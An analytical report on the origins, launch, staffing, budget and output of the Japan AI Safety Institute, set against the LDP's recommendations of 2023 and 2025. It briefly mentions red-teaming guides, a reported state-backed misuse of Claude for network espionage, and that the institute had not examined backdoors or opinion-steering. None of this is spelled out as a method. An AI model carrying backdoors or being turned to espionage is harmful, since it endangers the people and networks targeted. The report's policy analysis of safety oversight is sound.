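# The LDP's 2023 call for a Japanese AI safety institute and what came of it

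## What the party asked for in 2023

On 14 December 2023, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's ruling party, urged the government to create an AI safety institute quickly. Britain and the United States had announced theirs only the month before. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), a government body that works on methods for judging whether AI systems are safe, opened on 14 February 2024 inside the state-funded Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). By December 2025 the LDP thought the institute was too weak and asked the government to strengthen it drastically.

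In 2023, the LDP wrote two sentences about the institute itself. Whether the government delivered what the party wanted depends first on what the party wrote that year.

### Why a party paper carries weight

A party recommendation in Japan is not binding, but it carries weight because the cabinet needs the governing party's consent for most of what it sends to the Diet, Japan's parliament. Under a practice called *jizen shinsa*, or prior examination, the cabinet submits bills and budgets only after the party has approved them (Park 2025, *Recent Intraparty Dynamics in the Predominance of the Japanese Executive Branch*). Approval passes from the specialist divisions of the party's Policy Research Council to the council's board and then to the General Council. In exchange, the party's backbenchers (members without ministerial posts) have to support what the party has approved. Between 2013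 and 2023, an average of 93.1% of government bills passed within one session, and 93.6% passed without amendment.

According to the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Political Reform of the Japanese System of Government* (2009), a critical account of the arrangement, ministry officials court powerful party members instead of relying on their own minister, and the party's view often wins when it conflicts with the minister's. The Policy Research Council also sometimes issues proposals that differ from government policy, so it is not unusual for a party paper to call for something the ministries have not yet proposed.

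It is harder to say how strong this influence was in 2023. Park argues that backbenchers lost influence under Prime Minister Shinzo Abe and regained it under Fumio Kishida, who took office in October 2021. Kishida's faction had around 45 members, while the largest had close to 100, so he had to compromise. But in October 2023, two months before the recommendation on AI, he pushed for an income-tax cut without consulting the backbenchers.

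The party could influence an AI institute mostly through funding. Ministries can open a small office without a new law, but they cannot fund it for long without a budget the party has approved.

### The AI Project Team

The LDP's work on AI came from its Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs (the AI Project Team), part of the party's Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society, which Takuya Hirai headed. *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), a law-firm newsletter from Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, dates the team's launch to January 2023. Masaaki Taira, a member of the lower house, chaired the team. Akihisa Shiozaki, another lower-house member, was its executive director, according to a CNET Japan article that nishio copied in machine translation in *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*.

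The party and the government were closely linked. Taira later became digital minister, and in May 2025 he received the Headquarters' yearly proposals on the government's behalf, as the Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025) records. The two sides also drew on the same experts. The government's new advisory panel on AI, the AI Strategy Council, first met on 11 May 2023. Its minutes (2023) list Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor, as chair, and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and the lawyer Jun Okada among the members. The party's team had already quoted Matsuo and Kitano in its first paper, and Okada later helped the team draft an AI law. An idea that appears first in a party paper therefore did not necessarily start in the party.

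### The White Paper of April 2023

The team published *The AI White Paper* in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made large language models famous. The paper has five chapters.

In the first chapter, on strategy, the team asked for a new national plan for AI and a "command tower" to run it, noting that Japan was 29th of 63 countries in a ranking of digital competitiveness. The second chapter is about Japan's ability to build AI: skill in foundation models (large models that serve many purposes), more Japanese-language training data, and computing power that public and private users could share. In the third, on AI in government, the team proposed quick pilot projects, such as using AI to draft answers to parliamentary questions. The fourth is about private companies, which the team thought were slow to adopt AI. The team recommended that companies above a certain size appoint an officer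 responsible for AI and data.

The team's last requests concerned regulation. Japan had no binding law aimed at AI, and the team asked the government to study foreign rules and work out where Japan might need its own. It named national security, serious human rights violations and interference with democracy as the areas to look at. It also wanted Japan, which chaired the G7 that year, to take an active part in writing international rules.

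The party's English summary does not propose a body to test or evaluate AI systems. The nearest things to a new institution are an "AI hub" to put companies in touch with researchers and a support team to help ministries adopt AI, both meant to increase the use of AI. This suggests that the party added a safety institute to its programme some time between April and December.

The White Paper became LDP policy when the Policy Research Council approved it, as Taira announced in a post that nishio's *AI web3 White Paper* reproduces in translation. The party handed it to Kishida on 9 May, two days before the AI Strategy Council's first meeting. A year later, in the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) (the AI White Paper 2024), the team called its first paper the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI and wrote that the government had carried out most of it. The team was assessing its own work, but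 the council, the search for computing power and the drafting of business guidelines did all follow.

### What had changed by December

The LDP's second paper of 2023, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言*, was much shorter. This "urgent recommendation" on securing the safety of AI and promoting its use carries the Headquarters' name, and the party later credited it to the AI Project Team.

It opens with praise for the government. Kishida had launched the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries negotiated common principles and a code of conduct for AI, and the G7 leaders had published the results at the start of December. At home, ministries had agreed on a common policy for their own use of generative AI, and schools had guidelines. Its complaint is that other countries were already looking beyond rule-making. They had begun more concrete work on safety and had brought in people from national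 security and cybersecurity. The party gave four signs of this.

Britain hosted an AI summit in November 2023, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the same time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) went to the British Parliament that month. In its foreword, the minister called ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". In 2024, the LDP looked back on these weeks as something close to a contest for leadership in AI safety.

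The party also cited President Biden's executive order on AI. Tonomura, Okada and colleagues (2024), in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, a working-group draft on AI law for the AI Project Team, date the order to 30 October 2023 and note that it bound only federal agencies directly. In an English-language paper, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates Japan's AI policy across ministries, says companies were also to keep the US government informed about models with both civilian and military uses if training them took more than 10^26 computing operations. The last sign the party cited was a set of guidelines on secure AI development from government agencies of 18 countries, including Britain and the United States.

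Japanese officials had briefed the team on much of this. According to the LDP's list of the team's meetings, the Cabinet Office reported on the American order on 8 November, then returned on 29 November with the government's cybersecurity centre to explain the secure-development guidelines. No subject listed before 14 December mentions a safety institute. But the company Robust Intelligence had spoken to the team in July about AI risks and third-party certification, so the team already knew of the idea that outsiders might check an AI system.

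### The four requests

In the recommendation, the party first asked the government to turn the Hiroshima principles and code into guidelines for Japanese companies, and to spell out for each industry what problems AI raises and how to handle them. It gave programming as an example of work that AI was changing deeply. It also wanted the government to "advance consideration" of legislation to make sure that companies complied. This meant studying a law and moving towards one, but the party set no date for a bill.

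The institute comes next. The party asked for the following:

- a cross-ministry AI safety institute, which the government should create "promptly";
- the participation of a wide range of experts, in fields such as national security, cybersecurity and AI technology;
- closer ties with the American and British institutes, among others;
- work on standards and norms for AI;
- surveys and research on AI safety;
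- the training of people who can take charge of AI governance, meaning the oversight of how organisations build and use AI.

Some of the party's wording is loose. The experts are to "take part" (*sankaku*), which could describe a full-time researcher or a professor who attends a committee twice a year. The party's word for the institute, *kenkyūjo*, usually means a place where people do research. But the party used the same word for the American and British institutes, so it may just be a translation of "institute".

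The party asked the government to "endeavour" to secure the budget needed to handle risks, promote the use of AI and strengthen Japan's ability to develop it. The institute does not appear in this passage. The same request covers safety technology, where the party wanted more development work on AI and cybersecurity and on countering disinformation.

The recommendation ends by asking for dedicated staff in the secretariat that supported the government's two internal AI groups, the AI Strategy Team and a second team for international AI strategy. The members of both teams were all officials from various ministries who did this work alongside their main jobs, and the party expected the workload to grow. It did not ask for dedicated staff at the proposed institute, even though the same document described the weakness of relying on officials borrowed from other offices.

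### What the text leaves open

The party did not specify the institute's staff size, budget, host agency or responsible ministry. It proposed no legal powers for the institute, such as a right to demand information from AI developers or to delay a product. The only deadline it gave was "promptly".

The party also did not ask the institute to test AI models, before or after their release. The Japanese word for evaluation, *hyōka*, appears once in the document, where the party uses it in its other sense, appreciation, to commend the government for its speed. Research on AI safety arguably includes testing, and in Britain it did, but an institute that only read the literature and wrote reports would also have satisfied the wording.

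The party filled in some of this later. Legal powers came first, in a February 2024 draft law that Okada and others had written for the team as a private proposal from a few lawyers and an academic. According to the Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, it would have required developers of the most powerful models to arrange safety tests, including external ones, and to report regularly to the government or the new institute, with fines or criminal penalties for failing to report. In April 2024, when J-AISI was already open, the LDP asked it to study evaluation methods, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults. The party also asked the government for the budget and staff the institute needed, again without giving a figure. Staffing targets appeared only in December 2025, when the Cabinet Office recorded one of 60 from the party and one of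 200 from the prime minister. The LDP's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), its recommendation on strengthening the institute, made evaluation before release an explicit goal that same month.

These dates matter in judging whether the 2023 request was met. The December 2023 text contains no figures, so those from 2025 should not be read into it. If J-AISI had few full-time employees in its first two years, that may have been a serious mistake, but it did not go against the request. The same is true of its lack of power over developers.

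The vagueness of the request also makes claims of success hard to assess. In April 2024 the LDP wrote that the government had founded the institute in line with the December recommendation, and praised it as the third in the world and the first in Asia. But almost any office with the right name and a few experts would have been in line with that recommendation. Kishida had taken up the idea within a week, at the meeting of 21 December (minutes in AI Strategy Council 2023), and a vague request is easier to accept that quickly than one that specifies a budget.

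The government could still have failed to meet parts of the request, by taking two years to set up the institute, giving it to a single ministry, or letting the contacts with London and Washington lapse. The requested work on standards, research and training can also be checked against what J-AISI produced. Research is probably the hardest of these for a small office, because experiments on AI models require specialists with time and computing power, while a handful of officials on loan can write guidance and teaching material.

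## From the recommendation to the launch, December 2023 to February 2024

The government announced the institute on 21 December 2023, a week after the party's recommendation, and opened it on 14 February 2024.

Kishida made the announcement at the seventh meeting of the AI Strategy Council, which lasted 25 minutes. The agenda covered the Hiroshima AI Process, draft guidelines for businesses and the council's work for the coming year, but not an institute. Kishida raised the institute near the end of his closing remarks. According to the council's minutes, he said that Britain and the United States had created bodies for research on AI safety, and that Japan would set up its own by around January and work with them. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *AI Strategy Council* (2023), a short English notice, gives the same date for the meeting but does not mention the institute.

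The government missed the January target by two weeks. Officials were already comparing Japanese and American guidance on AI risks that month, work that J-AISI later published as its own. On 26 January, the Cabinet Office briefed the party's AI Project Team on the institute. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which oversees IPA jointly with the Digital Agency, announced the opening in *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) but gave no reason for the delay.

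### What Kishida added and left out

Kishida said the institute would research methods for evaluating the safety of AI and would also make standards. The party had asked for standards too, and for ties with the American and British institutes. But its request for research covered AI safety in general, so the government added the emphasis on evaluation.

It probably grew out of a problem the council had discussed on 7 November. Japan was about to issue voluntary guidelines, and the Cabinet Office was looking for ways to get companies to follow them. Its options included third-party certification and outside audits. In the minutes of that meeting, *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), one member welcomed the idea but doubted how much an audit could establish about fairness or bias, and noted that a system that keeps learning may change after the audit. Certifying an AI system requires an agreed way of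 testing it, and a body that works out evaluation methods would help develop one.

| Function | LDP, 14 December | Kishida, 21 December | Duties at launch, 14 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for evaluating AI safety | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Standards | Yes | Yes | Yes, for safety evaluation |
| Research | On AI safety in general | On evaluation methods | Surveys related to safety evaluation |
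| Work with American and British institutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training people in AI governance | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* lists accrediting AI companies among the functions the government had in mind for the institute, but neither Kishida's remarks nor the institute's duties at launch included it.

The government also scaled back the planned research role. Kishida had spoken of *kenkyū* (research) on evaluation methods. In *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), a design paper from February, the Cabinet Office and IPA wrote of *kentō* (examination or consideration). By June 2024, J-AISI was stating in a set of English slides, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, that "AISI is not an R&D organization." This differs from what Kishida announced, and differs even more from the *kenkyūjo* (research institute)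 the party called for, if the party meant the word literally.

### Did the party cause it?

The LDP's AI White Paper 2024 says the government acted in line with the recommendation. Strictly, this means only that the government's action matched the recommendation, not that the idea came from the LDP, though a reader could easily take it to mean both.

The government's accounts of the institute's origin do not mention the LDP. In slides from March 2024, the Cabinet Office quoted Kishida's statement of 21 December as the origin. In its plan for strengthening J-AISI, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), it named the British summit of November 2023 as the trigger and Kishida's instruction as the decision to create the institute. Kishida had attended that summit online, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

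J-AISI's account of its origins has changed. Its June 2024 slides listed the Hiroshima AI Process, the British summit and Kishida's announcement. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2025), an introduction to the institute, included all three. The July 2026 edition credited only the discussions in the Hiroshima AI Process and omitted the summit and the announcement from the timeline. This newest version makes the institute look more like a Japanese initiative than it was, since Kishida himself justified it by pointing to Britain and the United States.

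Officials may leave the party out simply because they work for the prime minister, though they do mention it at other times. The Cabinet Office named the LDP's 2025 recommendation in the 2026 plan as a reason for hiring more staff. Sanae Takaichi, then science minister and later prime minister, spoke to the ministries involved in J-AISI on 29 February 2024. She told them about the draft AI law from LDP members but did not mention their December recommendation. These omissions are weak evidence that the recommendation mattered less than the party thought.

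The timing of the press reports is better evidence. On 15 December, one day after the recommendation, Nikkei Asia reported that the government was planning a new body to study AI security, including the military use of civilian AI. According to a summary of the article, Best of AI's *ChatGPT, other AI to be studied for military risk* (2023), the body would bring in private-sector experts and concentrate on advanced products before their release, and the government would probably announce it at the council's meeting later that month. A blog page called *AI Safety Institute* lists a 16 December headline from the Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, about a new organisation that would work with its American and British counterparts. Officials could hardly have decided in a day what the body would do, what kind of staff it would have and where to announce it, so they were almost certainly planning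 the institute before the party published its request.

It is harder to tell when the plan for an institute took shape. The minutes of the council's 7 November meeting cover the British summit and the American executive order but do not mention a Japanese institute. One member said that other countries were moving fast and that Japan needed to go a step further. Hideki Murai, the deputy chief cabinet secretary who led the government's AI Strategy Team, made a similar point in closing the meeting and wanted the council to meet again before the end of the year. The plan may therefore have taken shape in the five weeks between that meeting and the recommendation. But the minutes are only a summary, Kishida was not at the meeting, and officials could have been discussing an institute elsewhere.

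Work was also already under way on the party's requests for business guidelines and for steps towards making companies comply. On 7 November METI was promising a draft of the guidelines by the end of the year, and the Cabinet Office was presenting its study of compliance. The LDP acknowledged in the recommendation that the government was working on guidelines. Asking for what ministries are about to do helps both sides, since the party can claim the result and the ministries can point to the party's support.

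The idea could still have come from the party. According to the LDP's list of the AI Project Team's meetings, ministry officials attended five of them between 8 November and 7 December, and members could have proposed an institute to them in private. An unclear entry for 7 December seems to refer to the submission of a party recommendation, so officials may have seen a draft a week early. The minutes and press reports do not show who first suggested the institute, but they make it unlikely that the published recommendation prompted the government to start work. More probably, the recommendation gave political backing to an existing plan, and perhaps made it easier for Kishida to announce the plan so soon.

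### How the institute works

J-AISI is more an arrangement between ministries and research bodies than a separate organisation. The February 2024 design paper describes a structure with three levels.

A council of ministries is at the top, with the Cabinet Office as its secretariat. It was to meet two or three times a year and decide the government's policy on AI safety, which J-AISI has to follow. The director of J-AISI chairs a steering committee under the council. Its members are section-chief-level officials from the ministries and representatives of the research bodies. The committee was to meet monthly, discuss J-AISI's plans and report to the council.

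A secretariat inside IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center does J-AISI's daily work. It began with five teams, for planning, technology, evaluation frameworks, standards and security. Kenji Hiramoto, the head of the centre, became J-AISI's secretary general. J-AISI had added a sixth team, for the use of AI, by the time of its *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), and by July 2026 it had reorganised the secretariat into three groups.

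Under a note in the design paper, J-AISI has to consult the ministries before it deals with institutes abroad and promptly report the results to them. That keeps Japan's position consistent, but it must slow down a small technical office that is supposed to work closely with its counterparts.

Five research and technical bodies take part: IPA, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, the National Institute of Informatics, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, and RIKEN, a large research institute for the natural sciences. METI left RIKEN out of its launch notice, but the Cabinet Office included it the same month. In August 2024 all five signed a partnership agreement with J-AISI for joint research and surveys, intended to draw on expertise Japan already had. J-AISI could present the partners' projects under its own name, but it gained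 no authority over the partners. In its 2026 plan the Cabinet Office judged that J-AISI had failed to become the body directing these institutes and was merely using their results.

The government counted ten ministries and agencies at launch and now counts twelve, although it has added three, those for health, agriculture and transport. The original ten counted the National Security Secretariat and the government's cybersecurity centre separately, although both belong to the Cabinet Secretariat, the prime minister's staff office. The current figure counts them as one. By that method there were nine at launch, which is also the number METI listed in its launch notice.

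The government made the membership broad, as the party had asked. Even the police and the defence ministry were members from the first day.

### The director

Akiko Murakami, the first director, came from the insurance company Sompo Japan, where she was chief digital officer. She joined IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo in 1999 and worked there on natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language). She then moved into software development, and left for Sompo in 2021.

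She kept her job at Sompo. According to the minutes of the council of ministries' first meeting, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回） 議事要旨* (2024), she told the ministries that she would run J-AISI alongside it. She also said that she had seen AI as a researcher, developer and user, and had thought safety important in each role. In July 2026 J-AISI still listed her as running the institute while working at Sompo, by then as group chief data officer of the parent company, Sompo Holdings.

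The government thus got a director with technical and business experience whom it might not have been able to hire outright. But J-AISI's head also had another senior job, while the British institute started with a full-time organisation supporting it.

### What the host agency made easy and hard

The main advantage of using IPA was speed. The institute opened 55 days after Kishida announced it, and the LDP praised the quick start in its 2024 White Paper. The government did not have to take a bill through the Diet, because IPA was already a legal body with offices and staff. The ministries set up their council through written guidelines, which were among the papers at its first meeting.

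Like Japan, the United States placed its safety institute inside an existing agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Department of Commerce, but Britain built its institute out of a taskforce that had reported directly to the prime minister. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) describes the British model as joining policy and technical decisions in a single ministry. In Japan, by contrast, the Cabinet Office and the ministries set the policy and J-AISI carries it out. The report calls J-AISI's governance "multi-layered" and hard to make agile, and describes the institute as a "virtual organization" whose members had to work under different rules on handling information.

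Funding was a problem from the start, partly because of timing. When Kishida announced the institute, the Diet had already passed that year's supplementary budget, which included about 300 billion yen for AI, and the government had nearly finished drafting the next year's budget. J-AISI therefore probably had to start with what IPA and the ministries could spare. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office still described stable funding as something to look into. It said the same of becoming a joint overseer of J-AISI. The government had avoided legislation by using IPA, but adding an overseer would require a change in the law.

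Hiring has been difficult too. At the council's first meeting, two weeks after the launch, Takaichi asked the ministries and research bodies to help staff J-AISI. A year later J-AISI reported a shortage of AI specialists, which it attributed partly to restrictions on the treatment of civil servants.

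## The institute's staff, money and work, 2024 to 2025

In January 2025, almost a year after it opened, J-AISI had about 30 people. In March 2026 it still had about 30, according to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Both figures include part-time staff. Between those dates J-AISI took on more work, including working groups with more than 30 outside organisations.

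### Staff

Only about 20 of these people worked solely for J-AISI. The secretariat gave that number in J-AISI's January 2026 slides, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果* (2026), and reached a little over 30 by adding people with concurrent posts elsewhere in IPA. The Cabinet Office counted the same way when it put the staff at 31 in April 2026, including people with concurrent posts at RIKEN. So about a third of the staff had another job. Across the six teams, 20 people is an average of three or four each.

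Sharing staff had some advantages. Kenji Hiramoto, the secretary general, said in answer to questions after a seminar in July 2024 that the secretariat was put in IPA partly because IPA's security centre already covered AI in its surveys. J-AISI could therefore draw on people who knew the subject without recruiting them. But even the two people in charge, Hiramoto and Murakami, had other jobs.

Despite Takaichi's early request for help, only three of the twelve ministries had anyone on secondment at J-AISI by January 2026. The secretariat wanted more secondees to deal with ministries and foreign governments, and to handle budgets and procurement under civil-service rules. This suggests that a small technical team was spending a good deal of its time on administration. J-AISI also wanted to offer stable jobs instead of fixed-term contracts, and to ensure that working at the institute would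 help researchers' careers.

### Money

The Cabinet Office gives only one figure for J-AISI's budget before the expansion of December 2025, which is 380 million yen from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. That is about $2.5 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used for its American figures. The Diet votes a supplementary budget during the fiscal year on top of the initial budget, often for one-off projects.

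J-AISI probably had more money than this. Divided among 31 people, the sum comes to about 12 million yen each, which would have had to cover salaries, offices, travel and any contracts with outside companies. IPA presumably used its own budget to pay the people with concurrent posts, and the ministries may have done the same for the officials they lent. J-AISI also worked on certification under BRIDGE, a separately funded government programme for putting research to practical use.

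The 380 million yen is best read as a minimum, because IPA's operating grant, the regular state payment that funds the agency, may also have covered some of J-AISI's costs. It is hard to say how much, and money paid as an operating grant is not always regular funding. In January 2026, for example, METI said the Cabinet Office would transfer money from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget to METI, which would pay it to IPA as an operating grant for a single J-AISI project on testing tools. In December 2025 the LDP was still asking the Cabinet Office and METI for stable operating grants, which implies that J-AISI had no regular income it could rely on.

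### Comparison with Britain and the United States

In April 2026 the Cabinet Office compared J-AISI with the British and American institutes and concluded that Japan had "overwhelmingly" less staff and money. The ratios below are calculated from its figures and its conversions into yen.

| | Japan | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, including concurrent posts | More than 200, of whom 90 are specialists | About 30, as of 2024 |
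| Money | 380 million yen, supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 | £100 million (about 20 billion yen), initial budget | $10 million (about 1.5 billion yen), fiscal 2024 |
| Staff as a multiple of Japan's | 1 | At least 6.5 | About 1 |
| Money as a multiple of Japan's | 1 | About 53 | About 4 |

The conclusion is clearly right about Britain, but the ratio of 53 is too high because it compares a supplementary budget for one year with the sum that Britain provided to start its institute. A better comparison uses a more recent figure. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026, the American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. That puts the British budget at around $80 million, or 12 billion yen, which is 32 times the Japanese sum. The years still differ,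 and the Japanese figure leaves out whatever IPA and the ministries contributed. But even if J-AISI had three times as much as the Cabinet Office listed, the British institute's budget would have been more than ten times as large.

The headcounts are not directly comparable either. The British institute had ten times as many people as J-AISI had dedicated staff, and its specialists alone outnumbered that staff by more than four to one, but the Japanese figure omits researchers at the partner bodies who worked on AI safety. The British institute had also hired people from Google and OpenAI, and it had privileged access to leading models and priority use of computing power.

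"Overwhelmingly" does not fit the American figures, which show a centre with about as many staff as J-AISI and four times the budget. But these figures were out of date. One week before the Cabinet Office presented them, J-AISI had put the American staff at about 60, the same number it gave for the European Union's AI Office. By November 2026 the American budget had not grown, and the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News described it as having no permanent leader and no longer publishing its research.

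The American centre's example casts doubt on headcount as the explanation for J-AISI's limits. According to the Cabinet Office, the American centre had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their most advanced models before release, while J-AISI had none. Its larger budget must have helped, but it probably mattered more that these are American companies with their own reasons to cooperate with the US government.

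### What the institute produced

In April 2024, two months after the launch, the LDP wrote in its AI White Paper 2024 that the bodies involved still had to turn J-AISI into a working institute, for instance by finding specialists. The party wanted it to become Japan's central point for evaluating AI safety. J-AISI was to study test methods, collect the latest research and news about standards, write teaching material for people such as chief AI officers (the executives responsible for AI in an organisation), and consider how third-party audits should work. The party also asked for a high-level network linking J-AISI and its foreign counterparts.

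J-AISI did some work on each of these. It began with a "crosswalk" that compares the terms and concepts in Japan's AI guidelines for business with those in the risk management framework of the American National Institute of Standards and Technology. J-AISI published it in two parts, in April and September 2024. A company that follows one of the two documents can use the crosswalk to see how far it also meets the other.

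J-AISI published two guides in September 2024 for organisations that develop or provide AI systems. The evaluation guide sets out ten aspects of a system to check, including the quality of its data. The red-teaming guide explains how to examine a system's defences from an attacker's point of view. J-AISI revised both in March 2025. It extended the evaluation guide to multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. After trying the red-teaming method on a prototype AI system, it added detailed procedures and reports based on the trial to the red-teaming guide.

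To use guides like these, a company has to turn each general heading into specific questions and find suitable data before it can test anything. J-AISI recognised that this discouraged companies, so in September 2025 it released an open-source evaluation tool with test data, which companies could use as it was or adapt to their own systems. The next month it brought together about ten companies to discuss what the tool lacked.

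J-AISI also took part in tests with other institutes. Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and Japan and Singapore co-chaired its session on multilingual evaluation. The members then ran joint exercises, and by July 2025 they had published reports on the second and third. The second covered how to test language models in different languages. The exercises were mainly meant to improve the members' methods, so they did not amount to a Japanese judgement on whether a particular model was safe to release.

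On 29 October 2025, J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Takaichi, by then prime minister, on the same day. The two organisations agreed to share information and good practice on evaluating models, to develop tools and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), and to exchange views on where the technology was going. The Cabinet Office's list of the main points does not include access to models before their release.

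The first result was a briefing in November, at which Anthropic described how a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on computer networks, with people doing only 10 to 20% of the work. J-AISI called the memorandum a first step towards working with AI developers more widely.

Some of the institute's work is closer to the standards and training the LDP asked for in 2023. By early 2025, J-AISI had given about 60 talks in Japan, and its staff had taught on courses for foreign officials. Members of its standards team helped run the Japanese committee on international AI standards. They also chaired the groups drafting two national standards, one of which was the Japanese counterpart of an international standard for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI. The guides for chief AI officers came out only in March 2026, almost two years after the party asked for teaching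 material of this kind.

J-AISI's *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*, a summary of its work in fiscal 2025, lists 13 activities. Six were guides or reference works, and none was a test that J-AISI ran by itself on a developer's model.

### How officials judged it

In April 2026 the Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI lacked the research resources for technical evaluation, and so had been unable to build evaluation tools or evaluate AI by itself. Institutes abroad had their own test environments and computing power and examined the most advanced models before release, while J-AISI relied on its partner bodies and had only recently started to use contractors.

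The Cabinet Office gave an example of each. The National Institute of Informatics, one of the partners, had made datasets to improve the safety of Japanese-language models, and J-AISI had supplied them to other countries under its own name. NEC and other contractors had developed software that automatically checks whether an AI system produces harmful content, and J-AISI had also published it as its own. This software is evidently the open-source tool of September 2025.

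J-AISI had also done little on national security. It had not looked for backdoors (hidden functions that someone builds into a system and can set off later) or assessed whether AI systems might malfunction by design or steer people's opinions. Although the police and the defence ministry were members, J-AISI evidently still lacked the capacity to do this work.

The Cabinet Office attributed all of this to a lack of staff and money. It wrote that, as a result, J-AISI had produced only safety guides for companies. That overlooks the joint tests and the work on standards, and the Cabinet Office had a reason to stress the weaknesses because it was arguing for a larger institute. But J-AISI's own plans support the main point. In February 2024, the Cabinet Office and IPA had given J-AISI the duty of studying a test environment. Two years later, J-AISI wrote that it would "start building" an environment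 for evaluating AI as a third party.

METI had reached a similar verdict in January 2026. It wrote that the institute had been short of staff and money ever since it opened, and that its work on safety and security was inadequate as a result. METI was criticising an arrangement it was partly responsible for, though it too was justifying new spending. Its concern was largely economic. Companies were starting to use AI-controlled robots and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Japan was poorly prepared to respond if one of these caused an accident that was hard to explain, and METI feared that this would discourage companies from using or developing AI.

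J-AISI made a case for a small institute in both of its annual reports. In the first, it described its staff as a small group of experts at the cutting edge. In the second, it conceded that it was small compared with its American, British and European counterparts but made the same case. In its view, AI safety covers law, data and intellectual property as well as the security of the systems themselves, and products change every few months. It argued that Japan's research bodies already have much of the expertise, and that a small office inside the government can bring it together and use it to inform policy without building another laboratory. It also thought that users wanted help with using AI as a whole more than they wanted deeper research on safety alone.

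This is a reasonable case for a coordinating body, but J-AISI was not well equipped to be one. A coordinator needs enough specialists to judge its partners' research, and some say over what those partners work on. J-AISI had about 20 dedicated staff and no authority over its partners. By January 2026, J-AISI itself was calling a larger secretariat essential. It still wanted companies and research bodies to help develop benchmarks, but under its plan the government would also be able to carry out evaluations.

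### The other requests of 2023

The government met the party's other requests to varying degrees. METI and the communications ministry published the AI guidelines for business in April 2024, and J-AISI has since helped to keep them up to date, but companies follow them voluntarily. The party had also wanted progress towards a law that would make companies comply. The Diet passed an AI law in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September, but it does little to secure compliance and has no penalties for AI companies. A government study group had advised in February 2025 that binding rules should cover only what companies could not be expected to do voluntarily. It argued that too much regulation could make Japanese companies hesitate to develop new services, and that even a law without penalties could influence companies by stating their duties. Article 16 of the law lets the government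 investigate harms such as deepfakes, and the Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to give technical support for this. The party had also requested dedicated staff to coordinate AI policy. It asked again in April 2024 for a stronger secretariat, so it was presumably not yet satisfied. The Cabinet Office now has an office for AI policy, which is an advance on teams of officials who all had other main jobs, but this does not show how many of the office's staff are permanent.

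## New targets and the expansion since December 2025

On 19 December 2025, two years after the LDP's first request, its AI and web3 subcommittee made a far more specific one. It published an urgent recommendation devoted to J-AISI, with a staffing target and proposals on pay, funding and oversight. The same day, Prime Minister Takaichi told two of her ministers to aim for a staff of 200, more than three times the party's target.

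### What the party asked for in 2025

The LDP set J-AISI two goals. The first was to have AI developers around the world commission it to test their frontier models (the most capable models of the day) before announcing or releasing them. J-AISI was to work with other public agencies and private organisations at first, build up its own research base later, and sign cooperation agreements with the leading developers. The second was to get better at evaluating cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders were both starting to use AI.

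J-AISI cannot require developers to provide unreleased models, so the testing goal depends on whether they think a Japanese test is worth the delay and the risk of a leak.

The party then made five requests:

- The government should take the British institute as its benchmark for the number and quality of staff, and should first go from 30 people to 60.
- Every ministry should send officials to J-AISI on secondment, and ministries that deal with digital policy should send several.
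- J-AISI should be able to hire experts from Japan and abroad on its own authority, at higher and more flexible salaries than civil servants get.
- The Cabinet Office should become a joint overseer of J-AISI's work, and should pay it stable operating grants together with METI.
- The government should consider hosting an AI summit in Japan at an early date.

The secondments were meant partly to benefit the ministries. The party argued that AI affects every field of administration, so each ministry needs to train its own specialists in AI safety and security. The party also requested stable grants for full-time staff, whom it had not asked for in 2023. It wanted the summit to help spread Japan's idea of "trustworthy AI" abroad through an international network centred on J-AISI.

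### Who led whom

The government had already chosen the target of 60 staff. *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (Asia News Network, 12 December 2025) reports that a draft of Japan's first AI Basic Plan called for "immediately" doubling the institute's staff of roughly 30. The plan, which the 2025 AI law requires the government to draw up, sets the direction of its AI policy. The LDP's digital headquarters discussed the draft on 10 December, nine days before the party published the same target.

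The party told the government to make proper use of the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, which already included funds for J-AISI, and did not ask for a new budget. The Cabinet Office had also already added a new item to its fiscal 2026 budget request for work by J-AISI and other bodies on the security of AI agents.

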